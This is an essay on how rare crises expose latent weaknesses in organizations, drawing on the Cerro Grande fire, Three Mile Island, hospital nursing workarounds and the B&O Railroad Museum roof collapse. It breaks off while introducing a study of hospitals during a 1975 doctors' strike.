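# How Rare Events Expose Hidden Weaknesses in Organizations, and What AI Developers' Crises Revealed

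## What it means to call a crisis an audit

In the study of organizations, a rare event is one so infrequent or unusual that the organization has little or no direct experience with anything like it. A plant explosion or the sudden loss of a leader can qualify. Calling a crisis an audit is shorthand for the idea, held by some researchers, that such events are informative as well as harmful. In their view, an organization in crisis has to do things that ordinary work never requires, which immediately exposes gaps in its habits, coordination and lines of authority.

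AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their crises are a good test of the idea because the firms are young, their systems are new to everyone, and outsiders have often learned how the firms work internally only when something went wrong. But the idea developed around physical emergencies, and a forest fire is the clearest place to start.

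### The Cerro Grande fire

On the evening of May 4, 2000, a crew at Bandelier National Monument, a National Park Service site in New Mexico, set fire to the grass near the top of a mountain, Cerro Grande. This was a prescribed burn, a fire that land managers light on purpose to clear dead wood and brush before it can feed a much larger one. Barry Hill of the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, later reviewed the fire. His *Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire* (2000) reports that the plan was to burn up to 900 acres and that about 48,000 burned. The 100 Fires Project's *Cerro Grande Fire* (2023) gives 43,000. More than 18,000 people had to leave their homes, and estimates put the damage at about $1 billion.

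The organization researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe built the opening chapter of *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) around this fire. In their account, the trouble began with a small problem while the crew was burning a narrow strip around the edge of the area as a barrier. The inner edge of the strip would not go out, so the burn boss, Mike Powell, let it burn inward. Around midnight he sent an exhausted crew of ten down the mountain with five others, which left six people to hold a surprisingly active fire. At about 3 a.m. he phoned the regional dispatch center to ask for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

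The morning call went no better. Dispatch asked whether Powell's side was declaring an escaped fire. They said no, they were trying to prevent one, and dispatch replied that it could release crews only for an escaped fire. Help came late in the morning, when some of the people on the mountain had been working for close to thirty hours. At 1 p.m. on Friday, with the fire over its line, Paul Gleason declared it a wildfire. Gleason was a veteran firefighter who had come as an observer and then taken command. Suppression went well until Sunday, when winds of up to 50 miles per hour drove the flames into nearby canyons and toward the town of Los Alamos and its national laboratory. Over the following days, the fire destroyed 235 homes.

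Weick and Sutcliffe name three weaknesses that the wind exposed: vagueness, incompleteness and shifting command. The vagueness is clear, since the plan relied on backup crews without settling when anyone could call on them. The incompleteness is also clear, since neither side understood how the other thought the system worked. The evidence on shifting command is weaker. Gleason was the most expert person there, and Weick and Sutcliffe suggest at most that people ignored many of his good decisions and that others may have been less watchful because he was present.

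The term "brutal audit" comes from the French crisis researcher Patrick Lagadec. In *Preventing Chaos in a Crisis*, Lagadec (1993) wrote that people's ability to deal with a crisis depends largely on structures they developed before it. The crisis is then "in some ways" an "abrupt and brutal audit", in which "everything that was left unprepared becomes a complex problem". In each of his examples, someone had made a claim that no one had yet had reason to check. A barrier that should hold back fire for thirty minutes burns down in under five, because the builders departed from the blueprints. An emergency plan turns out to be a thick document that no one has ever tried. Teams that thought they knew each other find that they had only exchanged assurances.

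Weick and Sutcliffe add that audits can be mild or brutal, and that mild ones often turn brutal when people fail to recognize them. For example, four prescribed fires nearby had escaped in the two weeks before the Bandelier burn.

### Basic terms

Given those four escapes, the word "rare" needs qualifying. Hill noted that federal agencies light hundreds of prescribed burns a year and the vast majority go off without incident, but escapes did happen. Cerro Grande was unusual because of where the fire went.

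A *latent weakness* is a gap in routines, coordination or structure that exists before the event and causes no visible harm in ordinary work. The best example from the fire is an error on a Park Service web page. Powell had rated the difficulty of the burn with a form from that page, which scored each factor 1, 2 or 3 instead of the correct 1, 3 or 5. His total was 87, or low to moderate difficulty, but the correct form would have given 137, or moderate to high. According to the National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001), the error was probably introduced when someone retyped or converted the file for the web. All five federal fire agencies had access to the page, and nobody reported the mistake. It would have done no harm on an easy burn in calm weather. At Cerro Grande, the Board concluded, a higher rating would likely have put more people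 on the mountain, although no rule tied staffing to the rating.

A *routine* is a repeated, recognizable way that several people get a task done, such as ordering a crew through dispatch. An *interruption* is an event that stops routines from running as usual and forces people to ask what is going on. On Friday morning the burn was no longer going to plan but was not yet officially out of control, and the ordering routine had no agreed step for that condition. People had to argue about what kind of fire they had before anyone could send a crew.

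The *trigger* is the immediate cause of an event, as distinct from the weaknesses the event exposes. For the destruction in Los Alamos, the trigger was Sunday's wind. The distinction matters because luck can determine whether a trigger occurs. Hill thought the firefighters were successfully containing the fire until the wind came, so in calmer weather every weakness on the list might have gone unnoticed.

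*Local repair* means fixing the immediate fault so that work can resume, without changing the arrangement that allowed the fault. On Friday the dispatcher and the park's fire manager got around their impasse by ordering crews for a wildfire already burning in the neighboring national forest, then diverting them to Cerro Grande. This got people to the mountain but left the disputed rule unchanged for the next burn boss who called.

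*Reorganization* is a change in who does what, who must be told, or who may decide. Hill recommended a reorganization in which qualified people from outside the responsible agency would review plans for risky burns. The superintendent who approved the burn plan had acknowledged that he was not technically competent to analyze it. The first official investigators, the Interagency Fire Investigation Team, went further in *The Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire* (2000). They proposed that neighboring land managers sign each plan, and that a park redraw any burn that could spread onto the land of a neighbor who refused to sign.

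### Two views of rare events

People who try to learn from a fire like this may be doing one of two quite different things. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) describes them as two views of what a rare event is.

One view treats a rare event as a matter of probability, usually estimated from how often the event has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies light 500 burns a year and that one burn in 1,000 ends in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent, and planners can ask what precautions that risk justifies. On this view, Cerro Grande is one more data point, and its details hardly matter. The difficulty is deciding which events to count. The region had just had four escaped burns in two weeks, but almost no escaped burns have reached a town with a national laboratory.

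On the other view, a rare event is an occasion for sensemaking, the work of figuring out what is happening and what it means. This view emphasizes the "enacted salience" of particular features of the event. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick used "enactment" for the way people bring events and structures into existence by acting, a process that starts when they single out part of their experience for closer attention. A feature has enacted salience when it stands out because people picked it out and acted on it. For example, Powell's 3 a.m. phone call is central to the story of Cerro Grande partly because investigators asked about it, took testimony on it and built findings around it.

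The audit idea belongs with sensemaking because it concerns what one event shows about one organization. It also carries the risk of reading too much into a single case, which March, Sproull and Tamuz discuss in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*.

*Learning Through Rare Events* (Christianson, Farkas, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2009), a study of a railroad museum in Baltimore, argued that what organizations learn "from" rare events matters less than what they learn "through" them. Learning from an event means working out how to prevent it from happening again. The Park Service did some of this quickly, taking the faulty form off the web once investigators found the error. An organization learns through an event when it finds out what it is like, as when Cerro Grande revealed that two agencies had attached different meanings to "standby", that a burn boss in difficulty at night ended up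 phoning people he knew, and that a dangerous plan needed no approval from anyone outside the park. Unlike a corrected form, these discoveries are relevant to burns that go wrong in entirely different ways.

Christianson and colleagues wrote that rare events reveal "unrealized behavioral potential" as well as weaknesses. Gleason, for example, had no role in planning the burn but was running it by Friday morning. An ordinary audit doesn't record that kind of potential.

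### Where the comparison fits and where it fails

An ordinary audit takes a set of claims, such as a company's accounts, and checks some of them against the facts. Cerro Grande fits this description well. Before ignition, Powell had confirmed the backup in his plan: one air tanker within two hours, a helicopter within four, and two crews within four. By Hill's count, help began to arrive seven to nine hours after the park first asked. Reading the plan would not have revealed the gap, because the plan met Park Service requirements on paper.

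Even this finding is less certain than it seems, because it depends on a phone call that the two parties remember differently. Powell said he called at 3:17 a.m. to order a crew and the dispatcher put him off. The dispatcher said Powell called to report progress and mention what he meant to order in the morning. The National Park Service's Board of Inquiry left the facts as disputed. If the response is timed from the calls at about 7:30 instead, the helicopter took three hours and the first crew three and a half by the Board's chronology, both within the plan's limits. So the fire exposed a dispatch system that could not deliver what the plan listed, a burn boss who failed to order in time, or some of both. Weick and Sutcliffe put more weight on the dispatcher, who deferred to an absent boss over the man at the fire. The Board put more on Powell, who it thought did not press hard enough.

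The fire differed from an audit in that nobody chose the sample. What it tested depended on wind, slope and the hour of the night, and many flaws went untested. For example, the burn plan allowed flames a foot longer than the park's own limit, but the Board concluded that this made no difference to the outcome. Investigators found the discrepancy by comparing two documents, which anyone could have done in April.

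No one had agreed beforehand on a standard for judging the staff, either. The Interagency Fire Investigation Team, which had about a week, measured them partly against a 1995 federal fire policy and concluded that the plan was flawed and that required policies had not been followed. The Board took five months and measured the same people against the Park Service manuals in force on the day of the burn. It found some questionable judgment but no policy violations. The Board explained that two cabinet departments had endorsed the 1995 standards, but the agencies had never fully adopted them.

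After a crisis, an organization may end up auditing itself. Five of the Board's six members worked for the Park Service. The sixth came from the Forest Service, whose staff managed the dispatch center, and two representatives of the employees under review took part in the deliberations. An accounting firm with such ties to a client could not audit it. These ties do not make the findings wrong. The Board's chairman wrote in his covering memo that the Park Service's policies, taken together, had proved "seriously inadequate", and outsiders such as Hill examined the same events.

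An audit also leaves the books unchanged, whereas this test displaced more than 400 families. Damage on that scale also affects how people judge what happened. The Board thought the size of the loss had influenced the swift call for accountability, and Hill began by acknowledging that his office had the benefit of hindsight and had not had to make decisions on the spot.

A crisis is an audit only in a fairly narrow sense. It can reveal real weaknesses that ordinary checks miss, but it may not reveal all of them, and people may disagree about what it revealed.

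### Five steps

The larger claim, that crises make organizations better, depends on more than the exposure of weaknesses. It has five steps, and any of them can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

The first is *concealment*, when the weakness exists but ordinary work does not reveal it, as with the web form. The second is *exposure*, when the event brings the weakness into view, as the wait for crews did. The third is *interpretation*, when people work out what they have seen, or fail to, as with the 3 a.m. call. The fourth is *reorganization*, when someone changes duties, notifications or authority. Eight days after ignition, the Secretaries of the Interior and Agriculture suspended most prescribed burning by federal agencies in the West. That was a strong reaction, but it does not count as reorganization because a suspension only stops the work. Outside review of burn plans would count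 because it would change who has a say in the work.

The last step is *retention*, meaning that the change persists after attention has moved on. Some retention is memory, as in NWCG's *Cerro Grande Fire Staff Ride*, an interagency training exercise in which firefighters study the decisions made there. Changed practice is harder to keep, and Cerro Grande was partly the result of an earlier failure to keep it. The 1995 policy was a response to the 1994 fire season, in which 34 people died. After Cerro Grande, the Interagency Federal Wildland Fire Policy Review Working Group's *Review and Update of the 1995 Federal Wildland Fire Management Policy* (2001) judged that policy generally sound but found that agencies had carried it out incompletely, above all where they had to coordinate. The group also found no effective way to check whether agencies were carrying it out, so it added a requirement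 for evaluation to the replacement policy.

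## Why weaknesses stay hidden in ordinary work

Before the Cerro Grande fire, nobody reported the error in the web form for rating burns. Researchers have found several ways a weakness can escape attention like this. Several people may each have part of a warning but never compare what they know. A backup may compensate for the fault, or a conscientious employee may fix it and tell nobody. Everyone may also know about the fault but have come to accept it as normal.

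### Scattered warnings

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner used public inquiries into three major disasters to study how large organizations miss foreseeable dangers. He found that the cases shared rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real danger, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. Unnoticed or misread warnings build up during what Turner called the *incubation period*.

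The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had an incubation period of at least eighteen months. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced the warnings in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In September 1977, a faulty valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio let coolant escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps added water, but the operators cut them back when they saw pressure rising in one part of the system, even though it was falling in the core. A core can melt if it gets too little cooling. The plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before it did any damage.

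Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. Kelley wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superior circulated the warning, but only one engineer replied, and he had misunderstood it. The warning then went to the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch left it unanswered for months. When a colleague asked him about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague wasn't sure which of two problems he meant.

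Meanwhile, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had worked out much the same sequence on paper. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. Two months later, in March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps and made a serious accident worse. There is no sign in Perrow's account that anyone at the company had compared Michelson's analysis with Kelley's memo. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, raise a similar question about whether anyone had compared them.

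### Overlapping defences

According to the psychologist James Reason, weaknesses stay hidden because of how safety systems are built. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared the systems' layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

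Some holes come from *active failures*, the slips and rule violations of people working directly with the system. Others come from *latent conditions*, which designers, managers and procedure writers create through decisions that need not have been mistakes. These conditions can lie dormant for years.

Good protection makes faults harder to notice. People soon find out when a plant's only barrier breaks, but if there are three, the first can stay broken unnoticed indefinitely. In an earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), Reason argued that elaborate defences make a system "opaque" to the people who control it.

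One of Reason's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The immediate cause was an oversight by the crew. But the crew was also too small and overworked, and management was pressing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. The docking facilities did not suit the ship, which, together with an unusually high tide, left it low at the bow. The staffing and schedule problems were presumably there on earlier crossings too, but they had not been enough to sink the ship.

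Reason also used an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes and classed 52 percent of them as problems of human performance, but Reason attributed only about 8 percent of the 387 to operators. That is a low estimate, because it matches the share for failure to follow procedures (16 percent of the 52 percent), which leaves out lack of knowledge and miscommunication, and operators could also have contributed to both. The data cover only faults that played a part in an event, so they don't show how many others were dormant.

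### Workarounds

Some weaknesses cause trouble every day, but the people who could fix them never hear about them. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, then interviewed twelve nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals because they were known for excellent nursing.

The researchers counted 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or unnecessarily that better use of existing information could have prevented. The other 166 were problems, in which a nurse lacked something she needed or something got in her way. For 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit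 now had less linen, and the people responsible for supplying it didn't learn about the shortage.

This is local repair, and it seldom led to anything more. Nurses drew someone's attention to the underlying problem only 7 percent of the time, even though the researchers counted any mention to a manager or the department responsible. One mention that counted came from a nurse who had received a child from intensive care in a specialized bed that should have stayed there. She phoned the intensive care manager to explain the mistake, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarizes an earlier report on this kind of behavior by Tucker and colleagues, also gives a figure of 7 percent, and describes only one instance in which anyone changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur.

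Most of the nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, so laziness does not explain why problems went unfixed. Coping with failures already took up 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which left little time to look for causes. Most of the nurses who discussed working around obstacles found it gratifying, and 70 percent of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope on their own. When they needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the fault. The burn boss at Cerro Grande had done much the same when he phoned people he knew.

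The study was small, one hospital supplied a third of the hours, and an observer would have missed any report that a nurse made later. In a follow-up, *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, Tucker and Spear (2006) observed 11 nurses for full shifts and counted 8.4 failures per eight hours, 6.4 of them in five common categories such as medication and equipment. They then surveyed nurses and managers elsewhere about the same five categories. Nurses recalled 4.5 failures in their last shift, while managers estimated 5.7. Only 26 percent of those surveyed responded, but these managers evidently knew that things went wrong several times a shift. Workarounds may hide the details of failures, such as which supply ran out, when, and why, more than the fact that failures occur.

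### Problems that become normal

In her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gradual change in what people accept as safe, which she called *normalization of deviance*. For example, a pump with a limit of 80 degrees might run at 85 one day. Engineers look into it, nothing bad happens, and they decide that 85 is tolerable. When the pump later reaches 90, they compare it with the 85 that caused no harm instead of the original limit. Each step is small, and each uneventful day seems to confirm the latest decision. The accepted limit can rise this way without anyone hiding anything or knowingly taking a large risk.

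The same thing can happen with people. *La vulnérabilité organisationnelle à la loupe* (Roux-Dufort, 2010) describes a store in the French retail chain Districat whose director was known for harsh methods that some staff considered close to harassment. Staff turnover was higher than at other stores, and colleagues who had to visit joked that they were going to Siberia. His managers regularly went over his head to complain to the regional human resources department, which got used to the complaints.

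Then the chain surveyed working conditions at all its stores, and the results confirmed that this one had a problem. The national human resources department compared the results with sales, found that the store was among the most profitable in its region, and concluded that the tension probably came with good performance. Some people in the department began to say the company might do better if every director behaved this way. A few months later, shortly before Christmas, the store's managers went on strike, the first time in the chain's history that managers had started such a dispute. After the strike ended, head office asked consultants to train store directors to deal with the media.

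Roux-Dufort uses the case to argue that a crisis is the end of a long process as well as the start of one. Fragility accumulates in the organization, and so does managers' ignorance of it. At first there are *anomalies*, which managers either miss or regard as normal. These combine into *vulnerabilities*, which managers can see but explain away, often by blaming something outside their control. A *rupture* follows, such as the strike, and managers respond with denial. In the final stage, the *crisis* itself, they defend their position and fall back on familiar responses, which would include media training.

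Roux-Dufort uses "ignorance" to mean a kind of knowledge, built on mistaken beliefs that managers share, which keeps them from seeing how small faults add up. This fits Districat well, since the human resources department had the survey results but misjudged what they meant. His further claim that such weaknesses persist only because managers don't see them fits less well, because an ordinary audit had found the weakness at Districat months before the strike and the company chose to keep it.

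The theory is also hard to test on a single case, because almost any crisis, traced backwards, will look like the end of a long build-up. Roux-Dufort does allow for events with no such history. The French heatwave of 2003, for example, exposed failings in government and hospitals that had not caused it.

### Safeguards that nobody uses

Emergency backups can fail without any warning, which reliability engineers call a hidden failure. In their simple model, an unused backup breaks at a constant rate λ, so a working one has a chance λ × dt of breaking in any short time dt. The chance that it still works after time T is then e^(−λT), and the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λT).

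Suppose an organization has 20 such provisions, including a spare generator, an emergency phone list and a deputy who is supposed to know how to shut things down. Let λ be 0.1 a year for each of them, an invented figure. After one year, each has a 9.5 percent chance of being broken, so the organization should expect about 2 broken provisions. After ten years the chance is 63 percent, and the expected number is about 13. Ordinary work looks the same in both years. Its staff may even feel safer in the tenth, after a decade without an emergency. If an emergency then requires all 20 provisions, most of them will probably fail on the same day, although they broke at different times over the decade.

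The model is based on a constant failure rate, independent failures and no inspection. In practice, failure rates vary, since batteries wear out faster as they age and a phone list can go out of date overnight when a department moves. Inspection also makes a large difference. If people test everything once a year and repair any faults they find, the average number of broken provisions at any time is about 1, however long the quiet spell lasts. But the test has to involve using the provision. For a phone list, that means calling the numbers to see whether anyone answers, not just checking that the list is in its folder.

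Provisions can also break together because they share a cause. Suppose one maintenance contractor looks after all 20 provisions and, in the extreme case, they all break together or not at all. After a year the expected number broken is still about 2, but there is now a 90.5 percent chance that everything works and a 9.5 percent chance that nothing does. This matters most when one defence is meant to back up another. Two independent defences, each with a 9.5 percent chance of being broken, are both broken only 0.9 percent of the time. If they share a single cause of failure, the figure is 9.5 percent. AHRQ, a US government health agency, describes this as distressingly common in health care, where defences fail together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, a rushed technician may mislabel an X-ray, and a surgeon who is also rushed may not notice.

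Skills can also decay unnoticed. In 2009 Air France flight 447 briefly lost its speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots put the aircraft into a stall, and the crew could not recover. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, argue that cockpit automation prevents many accidents but leaves pilots, especially on long flights, with little practice at flying by hand. The loss of skill is most likely to show in unfamiliar conditions. The analogy with the model is loose here, because a skill fades gradually instead of breaking at one moment. But automation is a clear example of a shared cause, because it can erode the skills of both pilots, who are supposed to back each other up.

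Most types of aviation accident have become less common, but loss-of-control accidents have not, and they accounted for 43 percent of deaths between 2010 and 2014. This gives some support to the argument that pilots are losing practice, though other explanations are possible.

### Accidents with no weakness to find

All these accounts assume that there was a weakness to find, but Perrow thought that some accidents might not have one, at least in any useful sense. In a *normal accident*, several failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand while it is happening. Such accidents occur in systems that are complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly affects others. Perrow counted small equipment faults and operator errors among these failures, but considered them unavoidable because nothing is perfect. An investigator can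 always find some, but fixing them will not prevent the next accident, which will involve a different combination.

This is a serious objection to the audit idea, partly because finding a weakness is convenient. Perrow pointed out that owners and managers would much rather call an accident "discrete", meaning that one thing failed and they can fix it, than admit that the system itself is the problem. Babcock & Wilcox explained Three Mile Island this way two months after the accident, saying that a valve had failed and the operators had not followed procedure.

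Perrow also gave little weight to the missed warnings. Karrasch insisted that communication had not failed and that the memo had been a low priority, and Perrow agreed. Utilities were sending about 2,000 event reports a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no reasonable system for analyzing them. Passing every warning to every plant would have overwhelmed the operators. Even if they had remembered the right memo, they would have needed to recognize the accident as the kind it described, and they didn't.

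Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, replied that Perrow's theory seems to apply to relatively few accidents, and not to Three Mile Island, its leading example. Hopkins argued that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident. Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from operators, and Hopkins noted that this explanation does so equally well.

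Hopkins has the better case on Three Mile Island itself. Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake, and Michelson had predicted it. Babcock & Wilcox sent Kelley's warning to all the plants concerned soon after the accident, so it could have sent it earlier. Perrow may still be right that the warning would not have helped the operators, but the danger was foreseeable.

Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* (2012), doubt that anyone will ever settle the wider dispute, because deciding whether an accident was inevitable always involves judgment made in hindsight. They note that even Perrow later regarded some disasters, such as Fukushima, as reasonably preventable. They also repeat a remark that Turner liked to quote from a colleague, that most organizations "operate in a degraded mode most of the time". If so, investigators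 will find faults even in organizations that never have a disaster.

It is still possible to distinguish a latent weakness from an accident of Perrow's kind. The best evidence of a latent weakness is a record from before the event, such as Kelley's memo or the Districat survey. Without such a record, one can ask whether an inspector with full access but no knowledge of the coming event could have found the fault. The Cerro Grande web form meets this test, since anyone could have compared it with the correct version. Reason accepted a similar standard, conceding that the idea of latent failures would be in trouble if people could identify them only in retrospect. An accident looks more like Perrow's kind if each part would have passed its own inspection and only the combination was dangerous.

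Even a fault recorded before a disaster may not explain much about it. To show that the fault made disaster more likely, researchers would have to check how common it is in similar organizations that had no disaster. This comparison matters because Tucker and Edmondson, who sought out excellent hospitals, found the same habit of fixing problems without reporting them in all nine, with only modest variation.

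## How an interruption exposes weaknesses and prompts reorganization

In early 2003, a blizzard brought down half of the lower roof of the B&O Railroad Museum in Baltimore. The staff then learned that the roof could not carry a deep snowdrift and that the museum's insurance policy had several gaps. Neither weakness had affected the museum's daily operations.

In *Learning Through Rare Events*, Christianson, Farkas, Sutcliffe and Weick used interviews and archival documents to study what followed the collapse. They argue that it revealed faults but also gave the museum an opportunity to become a different kind of institution, and that the staff strengthened their ways of dealing with interruptions as more came.

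### The collapse

The museum's main building is a domed roundhouse from 1884, where the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad once repaired passenger cars. The railroad's successor, CSX, spun the museum off as a nonprofit in 1990 with a $5 million endowment. When the storm came, staff were preparing the Fair of the Iron Horse, a celebration of 175 years of American railroading that was six months away. *The B&O Railroad Museum*, a teaching case (Augustine, 2009), describes the fair as one of the museum's largest projects and an intended turning point for a "long-staid" institution.

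The fullest account of the night is The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After a Calamity, a Railroad Museum Is Back on Track* (2005). On Sunday, February 16, the wind swept one side of the roof bare and left drifts up to six feet deep on the other. At 11:15 p.m. two sections gave way, broke a sprinkler main and set off an alarm. Steven Johnson, the facilities director, made his way through the snow and found the wreckage. The deputy director, Ed Williams, told him to get out immediately, but Johnson shut off the utilities first. More of the roof fell before morning, onto some of the collection's most valuable objects. The collapse also cut a three-inch gas line, so Johnson may have prevented an explosion.

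More interruptions followed over the next two years. The sequence below comes from The Chronicle of Philanthropy and the second part of the teaching case, in which Augustine quotes Farkas and Christianson's interviews with the staff.

| What happened | What it exposed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| The roof fell in | A roof that could not carry a heavy drift on one side | Johnson shut off the gas. Stefanie Fay, who ran fundraising, put her home phone number on the website |
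| Staff lost their building and cancelled the fair | Job descriptions that no longer matched the work | The director, Courtney Wilson, regrouped everyone into teams |
| The museum claimed on its insurance | No cover for about a third of the rebuilding cost, and a $5 million limit on damage to the collection | Fay handled the claim herself. Williams proposed building a repair shop |
| Engineers found that the upper roof did not meet the modern building code | No cover for the $2 million replacement | The museum built a stronger roof that looks much like the old one |
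| The closure lasted 22 months | Cover for salaries and other running costs for only 12 months | Fay raised nearly $1 million to keep the museum going |

The insurance gaps are the clearest latent weaknesses in the table. They existed before the storm, and anyone who compared the policy with an expert's estimate of repair costs could have found the largest one in 2002. The roof is harder to judge. It had stood for 119 years before a record snowfall of more than 28 inches brought it down, though the National Museum of Railroad History & Innovation, as the museum is now called, says it corrected "original engineering flaws" during the rebuilding. The job descriptions hardly count as a weakness, since few employers would prepare housekeepers to sort through a collapsed building.

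The housekeepers did it anyway. Wilson assigned them to the collections team, where they helped make sure nobody threw out anything valuable with the debris. A rare B&O tea bag from an exhibit about dining-car waiters was among the objects that survived.

Fay's work on the insurance claim is a less certain example of hidden ability. Museums with a claim this large would normally hire a specialist firm, and several firms called to offer their services. Fay asked Wilson to let her handle the claim, and he agreed because, he said later, he already knew how capable she was. The collapse gave her the task but didn't reveal her ability to him. It is also impossible to tell whether a specialist would have recovered more.

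The repair shop is better evidence. Experts had estimated that repairing the damaged trains would cost far more than the $5 million available. Sending them elsewhere would have used up the money and left the museum with nothing for the next repair. Williams suggested spending it instead on a shop that could use the antique machine tools the museum had accumulated, including giant lathes for turning locomotive wheels. The museum spent more than a decade repairing the damaged trains there, and it still uses the shop for other parts of the collection.

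### Interpreting, relating and restructuring

Christianson and colleagues identify three "organizing routines" in the museum's response: interpreting, relating and restructuring. These are much looser than a routine such as ordering a fire crew through dispatch, but they are routines in that staff returned to the same kinds of activity at each interruption.

Interpreting begins with an event that people cannot yet classify. They gather information, argue about what it means, and settle on an account good enough to act on. For the first two weeks, nobody at the museum knew whether it had a future, because that depended on the insurers. After meeting in a passenger coach in the yard, the board's executive committee announced that the museum would rebuild. Interpretation continued long after that. When visitors returned, five crushed steam locomotives stood behind plexiglass in the roundhouse,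 and Wilson called them "the greatest silent tin cup ever." He had come to see the damage as a way to raise money.

Relating means making and using connections. It starts when people need help or information and lack their usual channels, and it produces a group that can act together. Fay's home phone connected the museum with television stations and people who wanted to give money. Later, curators from around the country helped the museum assess the damage, and the state and federal governments gave about $2 million each. According to a news report carried by the railroad union BLET, a smaller railroad museum in nearby Ellicott City planned to donate part of the proceeds from its own anniversary celebration.

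Restructuring starts when people's jobs don't match the work in front of them. Managers move tasks, money or authority into a new arrangement, which may be temporary. Wilson almost at once told staff to "tear up your job descriptions." Of the three routines, only this one is reorganization in the strict sense.

According to the study, these routines help people respond and learn by updating their understanding and making the situation less ambiguous. The routines also reinforce each other. A new team sees things its members would have missed in their old jobs, and talking to others makes it easier to drop a mistaken first impression. Sutcliffe and Christianson report in *Managing for the Unexpected* that individuals manage to revise their understanding of a changing situation about 25 percent of the time, and groups about 50 percent.

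The study also finds that the routines became stronger and broader over the series of interruptions. The broadening is easy to see, because the first restructuring moved housekeepers onto a temporary team, while a later one created a permanent shop with four tracks, a 30-ton crane and a classroom. The strengthening is harder to show, because by then the staff also had more time, money and expert help, any of which could explain a bigger result. The best test would be whether the same people handled another emergency of similar size better with no more resources.

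The museum's staff may also have had some practice before the February storm. Christianson and colleagues treat the fair as a rare event too, and preparing for it had already required the staff of a quiet institution to do unfamiliar work.

### From museum to attraction

The study's largest claim is that an organization learns "who it is when it sees what it can do." In this account, people act in an emergency, notice what they have managed, and revise their view of what sort of place they work in, which then affects what they build next. The study argues that the collapse gave the B&O an opportunity to change from a museum into an attraction.

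The changes visitors found afterwards fit this description. The museum had new model railroads, wooden trains for children to climb on, a platform for boarding a short train ride, and an observation deck in the repair shop. It rented out the roundhouse in the evenings, when the 60-foot turntable served as a dance floor. Wilson's team hoped for 200,000 paying visitors in 2005.

But the ambition was much older than the collapse. In 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *Baltimore's B&O Railroad Museum Picks Up Steam* reported about 85,000 paid visitors a year and quoted a museum spokesperson who thought it should be getting 250,000. The fair was a revival of a 1927 show in which the railroad paraded its locomotives. According to Sutcliffe's (2009) summary of the teaching case, Wilson had been director since 2000 and already planned to revive the museum through the fair.

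The museum already had the idea of becoming an attraction, and the collapse probably made it easier to carry out. A working museum has to change its exhibits a few at a time, but this one was closed for 22 months with half its lower roof gone, so the staff could rethink almost everything visitors would see. But according to Augustine, Wilson feared on the first morning that the storm had put all his progress at risk.

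A less flattering explanation for a change of identity in a crisis is that some people gain influence. *After the Storm Has Passed* (Lee, Lampel and Shapira, 2020), a review of research on learning from crises, describes Glynn's study of the 1996 musicians' strike at the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra. The musicians wanted to invest in artistry and the administrators wanted to contain costs. Glynn found that the orchestra's identity shifted toward the claims of whoever could resolve the crisis. If the same thing happened in Baltimore, the museum became more of an attraction partly because its urgent need for money gave more influence to the people who could raise it, whether or not they had discovered anything about the museum.

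### Nineteen hospitals in one strike

A single museum cannot show why some organizations adapt and others don't. Comparing many organizations as they go through the same event would be more informative, and Alan Meyer was able to do this in 1975, when doctors in the San Francisco area went on strike. In *Adapting to Environmental Jolts* (1982), he treated the strike as a natural experiment on nineteen hospitals. Meyer compared such jolts to earth tremors, which can reveal hidden flaws in how a building was designed and built.

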